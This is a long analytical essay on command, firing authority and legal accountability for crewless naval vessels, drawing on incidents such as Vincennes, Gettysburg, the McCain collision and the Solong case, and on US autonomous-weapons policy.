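One solution is to load the vessel with an ordered list of command stations before the mission. It might accept orders only from the destroyer at first, from the cruiser after two hours without a valid message, and from the shore centre after six. The destroyer's crew would need the same list, so that they don't simply resume giving orders after three hours out of contact. If the cruiser has taken over by then, they should ask for control back. Each extra station on the list makes the vessel less likely to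 be left without a commander, but it also puts the codes in one more place where an enemy might capture them.

Meanwhile the vessel follows its fallback instructions, which the successor has to know. After six hours at 10 knots, a vessel whose direction is unknown could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 11,300 square nautical miles. If it is following an agreed track to a rendezvous, the successor can wait there. The easiest way to prepare for succession may be to give several ships a copy of the plan.

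### Civilian mariners on Ranger and Mariner

During the 2023 voyage, the Navy also tried putting a civilian crew aboard Ranger and Mariner, with orders to "observe, but not interfere unless absolutely necessary", according to Cheema and Sarandinaki. The master mariner on each bridge held the highest merchant licence, while a naval officer commanded from elsewhere. Press reports described a large red button that would stop the ship and return it to manual control within seconds.

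Cheema and Sarandinaki, Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, think the civilian's position could change what kind of ship Ranger is. Navies have long used auxiliaries, military ships such as tankers that sail under civilian masters and support the fleet without attacking anyone. If the mariner on Ranger is its captain, Ranger looks like an auxiliary. Before using it to attack, the Navy would traditionally have to commission the ship and replace the civilian with a naval officer. The Navy could reply that an officer already commands it remotely. Cheema and Sarandinaki find this less convincing if a civilian aboard can cut off that officer's control by pressing a button.

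The arrangement partly resembles harbour pilotage, in which the pilot often gives the helm orders while the master remains in command. But the master stands next to the pilot and can overrule a bad order at once. On Ranger, the mariner on the bridge could overrule, while the commander was somewhere else. The mariner was ordered not to interfere unless "absolutely necessary", but had to judge when that was. Pressing the button too early could stop the ship in front of another vessel in the formation, and waiting too long could lead to a collision.

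Cheema and Sarandinaki conclude that the remote operator remains responsible, however weak her control. That makes sense as a way to stop a state from avoiding responsibility by blaming a machine or a contractor. It is harsher on an officer who learns only afterwards that somebody has pressed the button. For trials, the Navy could reduce this problem by listing the situations in which the mariner must intervene and having the button alert the officer automatically.

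It is unclear whether the arrangement still applies. Squadron 1 was still operating both ships in July 2025. In its notices from 2026, the Navy credits naval officers and sailors with running the Overlord ships and doesn't mention civilian mariners. The mariners might have gone, or the Navy might just have left them out of an account of a ceremony.

### Ukraine's sea-drone units

Ukraine has spread its sea drones across several organisations. The navy formed a brigade for them, the 385th, in 2023. Military intelligence uses Magura boats through a special unit called Group 13, and the security service, the SBU, has its own type, the Sea Baby. As in an American division, each of these units has several boats, none with its own captain.

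The reason is different, though. When boats may make only one trip, the commander is needed for the attack itself, including the choice of target, the route and the timing of several boats together. If the same organisation prepares the boats and plans the raid, it also has less room for the kind of dispute that Division 13 could have with a carrier's staff. The drawback is that three organisations may have boats in the same waters, and somebody has to keep them out of each other's way.

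Ukraine's arrangement would suit Seahawk poorly, because a vessel that sails for months needs someone who knows its faults and stays responsible for it from week to week.

### Careers, and whether a commander needs time at sea

The sailor steering Seahawk in April was a robotics warfare specialist, an enlisted trade the US Navy has created for this work. Officers can follow a new branch of the surface warfare career, called SWO-U. DVIDS's *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet* describes the first two ensigns to do so. They spent twelve months with Squadron 1, leading sailors and helping to plan missions, and earned a specialist qualification before going on to the basic course for division officers and their first warship. Later in their careers, SWO-U officers are meant to alternate between crewed warships and USV commands.

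Officers can command a division of crewless vessels after their first tours as division officers. The U.S. Navy's *Surface Warfare Officer Community Brief* (2026) lists this command among the options for junior officers, alongside jobs such as tactics instructor. Cyrus Eradi, who took over Division 12 in May 2026, had been fire control officer on a destroyer. His counterpart in Division 11, Brian Wisbauer, had been weapons officer with a maritime security detachment in Guam (Davidson, 2026, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 11 holds change of command ceremony*). These officers therefore have experience in other posts before they take command, but they may have years less experience at sea than a destroyer captain, and some have probably spent little of their time at sea in charge of a bridge.

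A division's commanding officer may have to approve limits for a crewless vessel, with nobody aboard to correct them later. An officer who has never watched a fishing fleet scatter at night may set a passing distance that looks fine on a screen but is unsafe at sea. Those who want officers to have more sea time can also point to 2017, when two collisions involving American warships killed 17 sailors. The Navy later found deficiencies in the career path and staffing of its surface officers, according to GAO, the auditor that works for the US Congress. But those ships had full crews and officers from the traditional path, so the collisions are better evidence for good training than for time aboard.

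The case for starting early is that much of the work is unfamiliar to destroyer officers too. Miller says that working with fully autonomous vessels takes a "completely different mindset". In the NTNU experiment, experienced navigators did no better overall than gamers at taking over simulated vessels. But the experiment tested people at a console for a few minutes, and a commander makes the harder decisions, such as whether to send the vessel out at all, before anyone sits down at the console.

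American officers were arguing about specialisation before these divisions took their present form. In a series on CIMSEC, a maritime security forum, Jeff Jaeger wanted the Navy to follow the merchant marine, which made its officers specialise a century ago. Scott Mobley proposed a blend of technical specialism and general command, while Chris Rielage thought specialisation suited a peacetime navy better than one preparing for a near-term threat. The debate was about surface officers in general, but SWO-U comes closest to Mobley's blend.

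This compromise seems reasonable for now, provided the tours on crewed ships include substantial time in charge of a watch. The first two ensigns will give an early indication of whether it works, since they worked with crewless vessels before serving on a warship. If they take noticeably longer than their classmates to qualify as watch officers, the Navy may want to put the warship tour first.

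## Who decides to fire

If the US Navy arms vessels like Seahawk, somebody will have to decide when they may fire. On any warship, that decision comes after sensors detect an object and people or software identify it. If the decision is to attack, the weapon fires and somebody assesses whether it hit. An *engagement* runs from selecting a particular target to firing a weapon at it.

Crewed warships have automated parts of the firing sequence for decades. Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, connects a radar to the ship's missiles and can track more than a hundred objects at once. Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, shoots at incoming missiles in the last mile or so of their approach. The table compares both systems with a hypothetical crewless ship that fires only when an officer elsewhere approves.

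| Step | Aegis, with an officer deciding | Phalanx in automatic mode | Crewless ship with remote approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Ship's radar | The gun's search radar | The vessel's sensors, or another ship's |
| Identify | Watch team, using speed, height, route and transponder replies | Software, using speed and course | Software first, then a remote team using whatever the link delivers |
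| Decide | Captain, or an officer the captain has authorised | Software, once the crew have switched the mode on | Officer in another ship or ashore |
| Fire | Crew give the order, software guides the missile | Software | Software, when a valid order arrives |
| Assess | Radar and watch team | The gun's radar, which also corrects the aim | The vessel's sensors, if the link still works |

Aegis has an automatic mode too. The crew enter rules in advance about the speed, height and direction of a threat, and the system fires at anything that fits them unless somebody stops it. The captain has in effect approved the targets before they appear, but is on board and can switch the mode off.

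Phalanx can't query an aircraft's transponder, so the crew have to know what is in the air before they let it fire. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, but both aviators survived.

### Ninety seconds

Navies automated missile defence first because the curvature of the earth hides low-flying missiles until they are close. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect an object 4 metres above it at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√20 + √4), or about 27 kilometres. An anti-ship missile flying at that height at 300 metres a second reaches the ship about 90 seconds after it comes over the horizon.

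The crew can't spend all 90 seconds deciding. Suppose the ship's own missiles average 900 metres a second, the crew need 5 seconds to see whether the first one missed, and a second one must hit the incoming missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. The table shows how much time is left to decide when the incoming missile flies at 300 metres a second and when it is supersonic.

| | 300 metres a second | 900 metres a second |
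|---|---|---|
| Time from first sighting to impact | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Latest first launch that allows a second shot | 71 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Time to decide, after 10 seconds to confirm the track | 61 seconds | 1 second |

A trained officer can decide whether to fire at one slow missile in a minute, but nobody can decide in one second. Even a minute could be too short if several slow missiles came from different directions. Phalanx has far less than a minute, because a missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses its last 1.5 kilometres in 5 seconds.

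Anti-ship missiles are fairly easy to recognise, because very few harmless things fly fast and straight at a ship just above the waves. Shooting down a missile also seldom kills anybody, whereas waiting to fire can be deadly. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, on standby.

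### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iran's air force also used the airport. Seven minutes later Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official American investigation, compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's accounts. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily at an airliner's speed within a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. The officers believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Members of the watch team reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, and one operator reported a military code. Fogarty thought the code probably came from a different aircraft on the ground,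 because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield as the airliner flew away.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Nobody answered his ship's radio warnings. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had led the crew to fit what they saw to the attack they expected. He considered the captain's decision reasonable given the reports he received, and put much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. The official review also called for better displays, since the large screens did not show altitude. Officers had to read it off a small panel and work out whether the aircraft was climbing.

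This verdict was rather generous to the ship. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged it no threat, so the circumstances did not make the mistake inevitable. For crewless ships, the most troubling part is that a human approved the attack even though the machine had the right data. The error arose in identifying the aircraft, and the approval did not correct it.

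### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

Before dawn on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, in a group that had been defending itself against Houthi drones and missiles. Two American F/A-18 fighters were returning to the carrier. Gettysburg's officers believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain ordered the ship to fire. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived. Another missed the second jet.

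The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out, so the public knows less about the displays than about those on the Vincennes. The system showed two objects closing on the carrier. Press accounts of the report also describe trouble with the equipment that marks friendly aircraft, which would have made the objects look more suspicious than they were.

The investigators did not accept this as an excuse and concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his watch team could not help him understand it again. They also blamed weak cohesion in the strike group, too little training between the cruiser and the other ships, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a senior is about to make a mistake.

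Fogarty mostly excused a captain whose team gave him wrong reports, whereas the Gettysburg investigators faulted a captain who could have known better. In both cases, though, a room full of trained people who feared for their own ship had a few minutes to identify an aircraft and still got it wrong.

### When there is no crew to defend

An officer who remotely approves a crewless ship's attacks need not fear dying if the ship is hit. This should make it easier to wait for better identification of a target. It also weakens the usual reason for automatic missile defence, that sailors will die if the ship waits. A crewless ship might still need automatic defences if it carries costly weapons or protects a crewed ship nearby.

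However, the remote team may have worse information, because it sees only what the link carries and has no lookout on deck. It may also be smaller, with fewer people to provide the "forceful backup" that Gettysburg lacked.

The link to a crewless boat can fail between approval and impact. A boat at 35 knots takes about 103 seconds to cover its last nautical mile. If an officer approves an attack at that distance and the link drops a second later, nobody can call the boat back when a ferry appears behind the target. A navy can program the boat to break off whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link.

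The officer may also have to authorize firing much earlier, before the boat leaves. A boat that travels 200 nautical miles at 25 knots needs eight hours, and its operators may want it to keep radio silence the whole way. What the officer can sensibly approve in advance depends on which decisions will be left to the software.

| What the officer approves | Example | What the software still decides | What may change before the attack |
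|---|---|---|---|
| A target | One dock at known coordinates | The route and the moment of impact | Civilians may arrive at the dock |
| An area | Any enemy warship in a marked stretch of sea for six hours | Which vessels are enemy warships | Other ships may enter the area |
| A mission | Stop enemy landing craft from reaching an island this week | Where to search, what to attack and in what order | The two sides may agree a ceasefire |

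Approving a moving ship as a target is harder than approving a dock. Two hours after the last sighting, a ship that can make 15 knots may be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of that position, an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles. The crewless boat has to find the ship again and recognise it as the same one, so approving the ship begins to resemble approving an area.

The risk in approving an area depends heavily on the traffic. Suppose the software recognises an enemy warship 98% of the time and mistakes any other vessel for one 2% of the time. With one warship and 39 other vessels in the area, it will on average label 0.98 real warships and 39 × 0.02 = 0.78 other vessels as targets, so about 44% of its targets will be wrong. With only four other vessels, the figure falls to about 8%. Using the software might therefore be reckless in a busy strait even if it is acceptable in an empty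 sea, and an officer who approves an area for six hours has to predict the traffic for all six.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The principle of *distinction* requires attackers to direct attacks at military targets, not civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precaution* requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military.

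Software could sometimes tell military ships from civilian ones, because warships have recognisable shapes, radars and sounds. Proportionality is harder to delegate to software, because the military value of a target can change. Sinking a landing craft might justify some risk to a fishing boat on the day of an invasion, but not a week after the invasion has failed. An officer could weigh this in advance for a single target, but would find it difficult for a mission of several days.

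The duty to call off an attack is especially hard to meet when a crewless vessel is out of contact. An officer on a crewed ship who learns that the supposed warship is a ferry can order the crew to stop, but the sensors of a crewless ship without a link may record the ferry's shape without any person knowing. A navy could reply that calling off the attack was not feasible. That reply is weak if the navy chose to send the vessel on a mission where it expected to lose contact and gave it no way to stop an attack on its own.

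### Naval mines as a precedent

Navies have long used weapons that attack with nobody watching. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whether a battleship's or a fishing boat's. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 addresses this danger by restricting how navies lay mines and by requiring drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. It does not require anyone to approve each explosion.

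Under the 1907 rules on naval mines, an anchored contact mine must become harmless if it breaks loose. Navies may not lay such mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop commercial shipping. They must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping, and they must remove their mines after the war. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court relied on general principles because the 1907 rules apply in wartime.

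The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, in service from the late 1970s, came closer to a modern autonomous weapon. It sat on the seabed, listened for submarines, and released a torpedo at one that matched its settings. People decided where to lay it and which sounds would trigger it, which amounts to approving attacks within an area.

Mines are therefore a real but narrow precedent for attacks without individual approval. A warning on a chart can protect other ships from mines because mines stay where the navy put them, but a crewless vessel moves, and a navy that wants surprise won't publish its patrol area. A vessel with cameras can also tell a ferry from a warship, which a contact mine can't, so its users have less excuse for hitting the ferry. The parts of mine law worth carrying over are a limited area, a limited time and a way to make the weapon harmless when the time is up.

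### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Its original definition covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on (Federation of American Scientists). The directive does not ban these weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office at the time of the revision, said that it prohibits no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

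Its central requirement is that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, a person must judge the conditions the weapon will face and choose to send it, but the weapon may then act by itself, without a human approving each attack. It could therefore be enough for a person to approve an area, or perhaps a mission.

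Other conditions make it harder to approve a long or vague mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists tests against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and a time limit on engagements. Under the 2023 text, a system that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or seek further input from an operator. The 2012 edition also had a rule for uncrewed platforms whose weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a platform lost its link, it was not to choose new targets. A boat could thus continue towards the ship its operator had picked but not switch to another.

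US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised defences against missiles and similar objects on crewed ships, and the 2023 edition extended this exemption to the defence of remotely operated or autonomous vessels. The extension is convenient for a navy, but it treats a crewless ship as if it needed the same fast protection as a ship with 300 people aboard.

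The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new edition seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must by law tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days and give its reasons. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would limit those risks if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

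A Senate committee wanted to write the existing principle into law and make it more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would require operators to be able to supervise a system and intervene in or end its actions. The system would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to keep records of how it selected targets. A crewless ship could meet these conditions with a working link, but its operator could not intervene while it was in radio silence. The committee also proposed a central record of failures and near misses, which would help to show whether operators can use these powers in practice.

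Military doctrine seems to be moving towards less human involvement. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished targeting guide that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guide says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the guide if the official meant only the present. The two statements give little indication of what the revised directive will allow.

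KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by GAO, the congressional auditor, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are not binding. Still, monitoring after deployment matters a great deal for a weapon that meets new traffic and countermeasures on every voyage.

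It can also be unclear what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. The legal review of a drone boat would then extend to parts that are not aboard. The radar may be on a destroyer, the software in a centre ashore and the missile on a crewless vessel 50 miles away.

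### The UN talks of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty.

The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as calling this a "significant achievement" and saying a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity.

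About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, so some kind of text by 2028 is quite plausible, but a binding one looks doubtful unless at least three military powers change their position.

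The effect of new rules on ships would depend on their wording. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A vessel that attacks warships or missiles targets objects, even though a warship has people in it. Most naval systems would therefore probably be restricted rather than prohibited, unless they were too unpredictable.

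### Sea drones in combat

Ukraine's videos of successful sea-drone attacks in the Black Sea typically show the view from the boat's camera until impact. This is reasonable evidence that a person was steering in those attacks and could have turned the boat away. But Ukraine chooses which videos to release. It doesn't publish how many boats lost their link to the operator, what those boats did next, or how many attacks hit nothing.

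Anadolu's *US sea drones enter combat* cites the Atlantic Council's view that Ukraine's sea drones helped make Russia's Black Sea Fleet more cautious and defensive. Some later attacks raise a sharper question about whether the target was military or civilian. In November 2025 Ukraine's security service said it had struck two tankers, Kairos and Virat, which it linked to Russia's efforts to evade oil sanctions. An operator watching the camera could not settle in the last minute whether these tankers were lawful targets. That was the difficult decision, because a merchant ship is normally protected from attack unless it contributes to military action.

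The security service had shown an upgraded boat the month before, and press reports described its AI-assisted system for telling friend from foe. It is not clear whether the software only advises the operator or can choose a target after the link fails.

The United States first used sea drones in combat on 12 July 2026, when three Corsair boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. The strike was part of a larger wave of attacks by aircraft, ships and drones. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) relays the account of US Central Command, which released video of smoke after an explosion. According to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026), the Corsair has a range of over 1,000 nautical miles and can carry 1,000 pounds.

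In its account, Central Command does not say whether an operator guided the boats at the end, whether the link held, or how much damage they did. The boats can run autonomously or under remote supervision, so knowing the model doesn't tell us which happened here. The target was a fixed facility, and somebody presumably chose it before launch. Even if the boats covered the last miles by themselves, the decision was closer to approving a target than approving an area. The attack is therefore little evidence of whether software can pick out a warship in traffic.

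A month earlier, a Corsair had rescued the two helicopter pilots off Oman. When the same type of boat carries out both rescues and attacks, a ship's crew who see one approaching can't tell which it is doing. They may have to decide within a minute or two whether to fire on it.

### Should a human approve every attack?

One argument for individual approval is that it limits how far a mistake can spread. An officer who approves attacks one at a time can stop after the first bad result. Without individual approval, 20 boats with the same faulty software may all attack the wrong kind of ship before anybody finds out. Approval close to the moment of attack also uses the latest information, including facts that no sensor on the vessel can detect, such as a ceasefire or a neutral government's warning that its ferry is running late. And individual approval identifies the person who made the decision,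 though that person's criminal liability is a separate matter.

Opponents of requiring human approval can reply that people approved the firing in both the Vincennes and Gettysburg incidents. People under pressure see what they expect to see, and an officer who receives dozens of correct recommendations may start approving them without looking, as happens with other automation. This is a strong objection to treating approval as a guarantee, but a weaker argument for letting software decide, because no navy seems to have published how often its software misidentifies ships in real traffic. The data recorded aboard Vincennes were correct, but they don't show how an automatic system would have acted on them. A system with a simple rule that treated any unanswering aircraft on an approach course as hostile might have fired sooner.

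The practical objection is stronger. An enemy who knows that every attack needs approval can disarm the vessel by jamming its communications. Sending video and receiving orders may also reveal its position. If an opponent allows its vessels to fire without approval, a navy that insists on approval may lose engagements it would otherwise win. Against fast missiles, individual approval is impossible, as the one-second margin shows. A rule requiring approval for every attack would forbid Phalanx's automatic mode, which navies have relied on for more than 40 years.

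A single rule for every attack therefore makes little sense. Human approval of each attack seems right when the target is a ship or an aircraft that might be carrying civilians, which covers the great majority of hard cases at sea. For a fixed military target, an officer could approve the attack before launch, provided the approval expires after a few hours and the vessel requests approval again whenever it has a link. Automatic fire at incoming missiles is easiest to justify when the crewless ship is protecting people on a ship nearby. When it is alone, holding fire is usually an acceptable risk if the object might be an aircraft. Under these rules a navy would sometimes let an enemy ship escape, or lose a $40 million vessel, because no officer could answer in time.

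## Who answers when something goes wrong

After a ship kills somebody, an admiral, a jury, an insurer and a licensing authority may all examine the same few minutes, each applying a different test. A captain can therefore lose command without having committed a crime, and an owner can owe millions even if nobody in the company broke the criminal law.

| Form of accountability | Who faces it | Test | Usual result |
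|---|---|---|---|
| Naval discipline | Officers and sailors | Did this person neglect a duty they knew about, or should have known about? | Reprimand, loss of pay or rank, dismissal |
| Criminal law | Individuals, and in some countries companies | Did the accused commit every element of an offence, with the required state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt? | Prison or a fine |
| Compensation | Owners, operators, manufacturers, sometimes governments | Did their fault, or their defective product, probably cause the loss? | Payment |
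| State responsibility | States | Did conduct attributable to the state breach an international obligation? | Reparation, usually to another state |
| Professional sanction | Licensed officers and naval commanders | Is this person still fit for the licence or the post? | Loss of the licence or of command |

Under US Navy rules, a commanding officer's responsibility is "absolute", so investigators should question that officer first. To convict, a court-martial still needs evidence that the officer neglected a duty.

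### Lost steering on USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching the Singapore Strait in heavy traffic. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage the wheel and the engines together, so he ordered a second sailor to take the engines at the next console. While transferring the engine controls on touchscreens, the sailors unknowingly transferred the steering too. The helmsman found that the wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering.

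According to the Navy's report of November 2017, the ship never lost its steering. The rudder returned to the centre when control moved, and the ship began to swing to port. The captain ordered less speed, but the two throttles were no longer linked, and the sailor slowed only the port propeller. The starboard propeller kept turning the ship to port for another 68 seconds. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten American sailors died.

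The Navy removed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet within days, and later the ship's captain and executive officer. It initially announced charges against the captain that included negligent homicide, but in May 2018 he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a reprimand, forfeited $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire. The chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system also pleaded guilty to dereliction and lost one rank.

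The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the collision was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which had led to poor training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design had made the errors more likely. The steering was in a backup mode in which one console could take control without the other giving it up. A court-martial could not try the civilians who had designed the screens. In 2022, a federal judge in New York assigned 80% of the fault in the civil case to the United States and 20% to the tanker's side.

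Both senior and junior people were therefore blamed, but the only people convicted were two who had been aboard the ship, where the controls had confused almost everybody on the bridge. This accident involved confusion over two consoles a metre apart. On a crewless ship, control may be with a shore centre, a backup centre or software, which could make it even harder to tell who is responsible.

### The master of the Solong

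On the morning of 10 March 2025, the small container ship Solong ran at 16 knots into the Stena Immaculate, a tanker anchored off the Humber with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The collision killed Mark Pernia, an able seaman working at the Solong's bow. The Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on the bridge. He claimed to have been confused about his steering.

In February 2026 a London jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter. In English law this requires that the defendant breached a duty of care and so caused the death, that a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death, and that the conduct was bad enough to deserve criminal punishment. The trial judge sentenced him to six years, of which he must serve four before he is eligible for release (Baker, 2026, *R v Vladimir Motin*).

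Motin told the court that he had seen the tanker from eight miles away, had waited until it was one mile away to turn, and had then failed to switch from autopilot to manual steering. He said he had mistaken a sticker of a robot's head, which marked the autopilot button, for a smiley face that meant manual steering. In a separate ruling on the facts, Baker called this explanation a lie. Another master had explained the stickers to Motin in April 2024, and Motin had sailed with them for months without difficulty.

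The judge thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout for well over half an hour and never noticed the tanker. The evidence was mostly indirect. Motin did almost nothing for a full minute after the impact. He said nothing to his crew about a steering failure, and his chief engineer understood him to mean that he had seen the tanker only at the last moment. WhatsApp messages from Motin's wife that afternoon also supported the judge's view.

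This finding helped Motin. If Motin's account had been true, he would have watched his ship approach the tanker for nearly two minutes without stopping the engines or sounding an alarm, which the judge considered worse than failing to look. The judge also found that Motin had routinely sailed with the bridge watch alarm switched off. The alarm sounds when the officer on watch stops responding, but the judge did not find that it would have prevented the collision.

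The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch has a wider remit than the criminal court had. Its interim report, MAIB (2025), lists subjects of inquiry including watchkeeping on both ships, manning, fatigue, maintenance and the use of the area as an anchorage. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, according to Riviera's report on the investigators' findings, and the tanker's second officer was on a 12-hour anchor watch.

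Motin's conviction seems fair. He had a window, a working radar and a throttle within reach, so the ship's automation doesn't excuse him. A remote officer who ignored a working display for half an hour could plausibly face the same charge. But if the link was down or the display was wrong, the comparison would fail, because a court would have to ask what the officer could have known.

### Who pays after a collision

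According to Reuters' *Owner of Ship That Hit U.S. Tanker Seeks to Limit Liability* (2025), the tanker's operators brought a separate claim for money against the Solong's owner three weeks after the collision, and the owner had already asked the Admiralty Court in London to cap its liability.

Compensation for collisions between merchant ships generally depends on fault. Under the Collision Convention of 1910, each ship is liable in proportion to its share of the fault. The convention abolished legal presumptions of fault, and if the cause remains in doubt, those who suffered the losses bear them. Anyone who sues the owner of a crewless ship therefore has to show what went wrong on board, even though no one was there to see it.

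On a crewed ship, "fault of the vessel" means in practice that somebody navigated badly. If software turns a crewless ship the wrong way, even though the owner chose the software carefully, kept it up to date and used it within its limits, the owner can argue that no person was at fault. A claimant can reply that the ship broke the Collision Regulations, which should be enough whoever or whatever was steering. The claimant's argument seems better, because otherwise an owner could reduce its liability by removing the crew, but courts have not settled the point.

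Even an owner at fault can usually limit what it pays. Under a 1976 convention, amended in 1996, the cap depends on the ship's tonnage and not on the damage. The convention states it in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth roughly $1.40. For a ship of 5,000 gross tonnage the current limits are:

- deaths and injuries: 3.02 million + (3,000 × 1,208) = 6.64 million SDR, or about $9 million
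- other claims: 1.51 million + (3,000 × 604) = 3.32 million SDR, or just under $5 million

Under Article 4, the owner loses the liability cap only if the loss resulted from its personal act or omission, committed either with intent to cause such loss or recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result. A master's gross negligence does not normally count as the owner's personal act.

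The tanker's side tried to overcome the cap on liability by alleging that the Solong's owners had knowingly let the ship sail with problems, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* (2026). On 22 May 2026 the judge who had sentenced Motin struck out that argument. Solicitors Journal's *Solong v Samskip* explains that he held it gave no reasonable basis for resisting the cap. According to gCaptain's *UK Court Upholds Virtually Unbreakable Liability Shield in Solong Stena Immaculate Collision*, the decision reinforces a protection that claimants can almost never break.

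Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *MS Solong Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG and Another v Samskip Multimodal* (2026) lists, among the issues in that case, whether the "designated person ashore", an official who links each ship with the company's top management, was the owner's "directing mind and will". When the master and operators of a crewless ship also work ashore, claimants will be tempted to argue that their mistakes are the company's own. Working ashore should not be enough to establish that, since the question is who holds the company's authority at the top. Claimants would have a much stronger case if a director had read a warning that the software missed small boats and sent the ship out anyway. They would still have to prove that the director knew the loss would probably happen, which is hard to show for any single voyage.

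The cap on liability may also lead claimants to pursue software makers. It protects owners, charterers, managers and operators, and the people whose acts they answer for. A company that runs a remote operations centre probably counts as a manager or operator, but an independent software supplier probably doesn't, so it could face an unlimited claim for the same accident.

A shipowner would usually sue the supplier for breach of contract, though the contract may well exclude liability for most of the loss. Third parties, who have no contract with the supplier, can claim that it was negligent or, in some countries, that its product was defective, which doesn't require proof of negligence. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product. A court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively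 difficult, or when the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. The directive covers death and injury but not property used only for work, so a fisherman's family could claim for his death but not for the loss of his boat.

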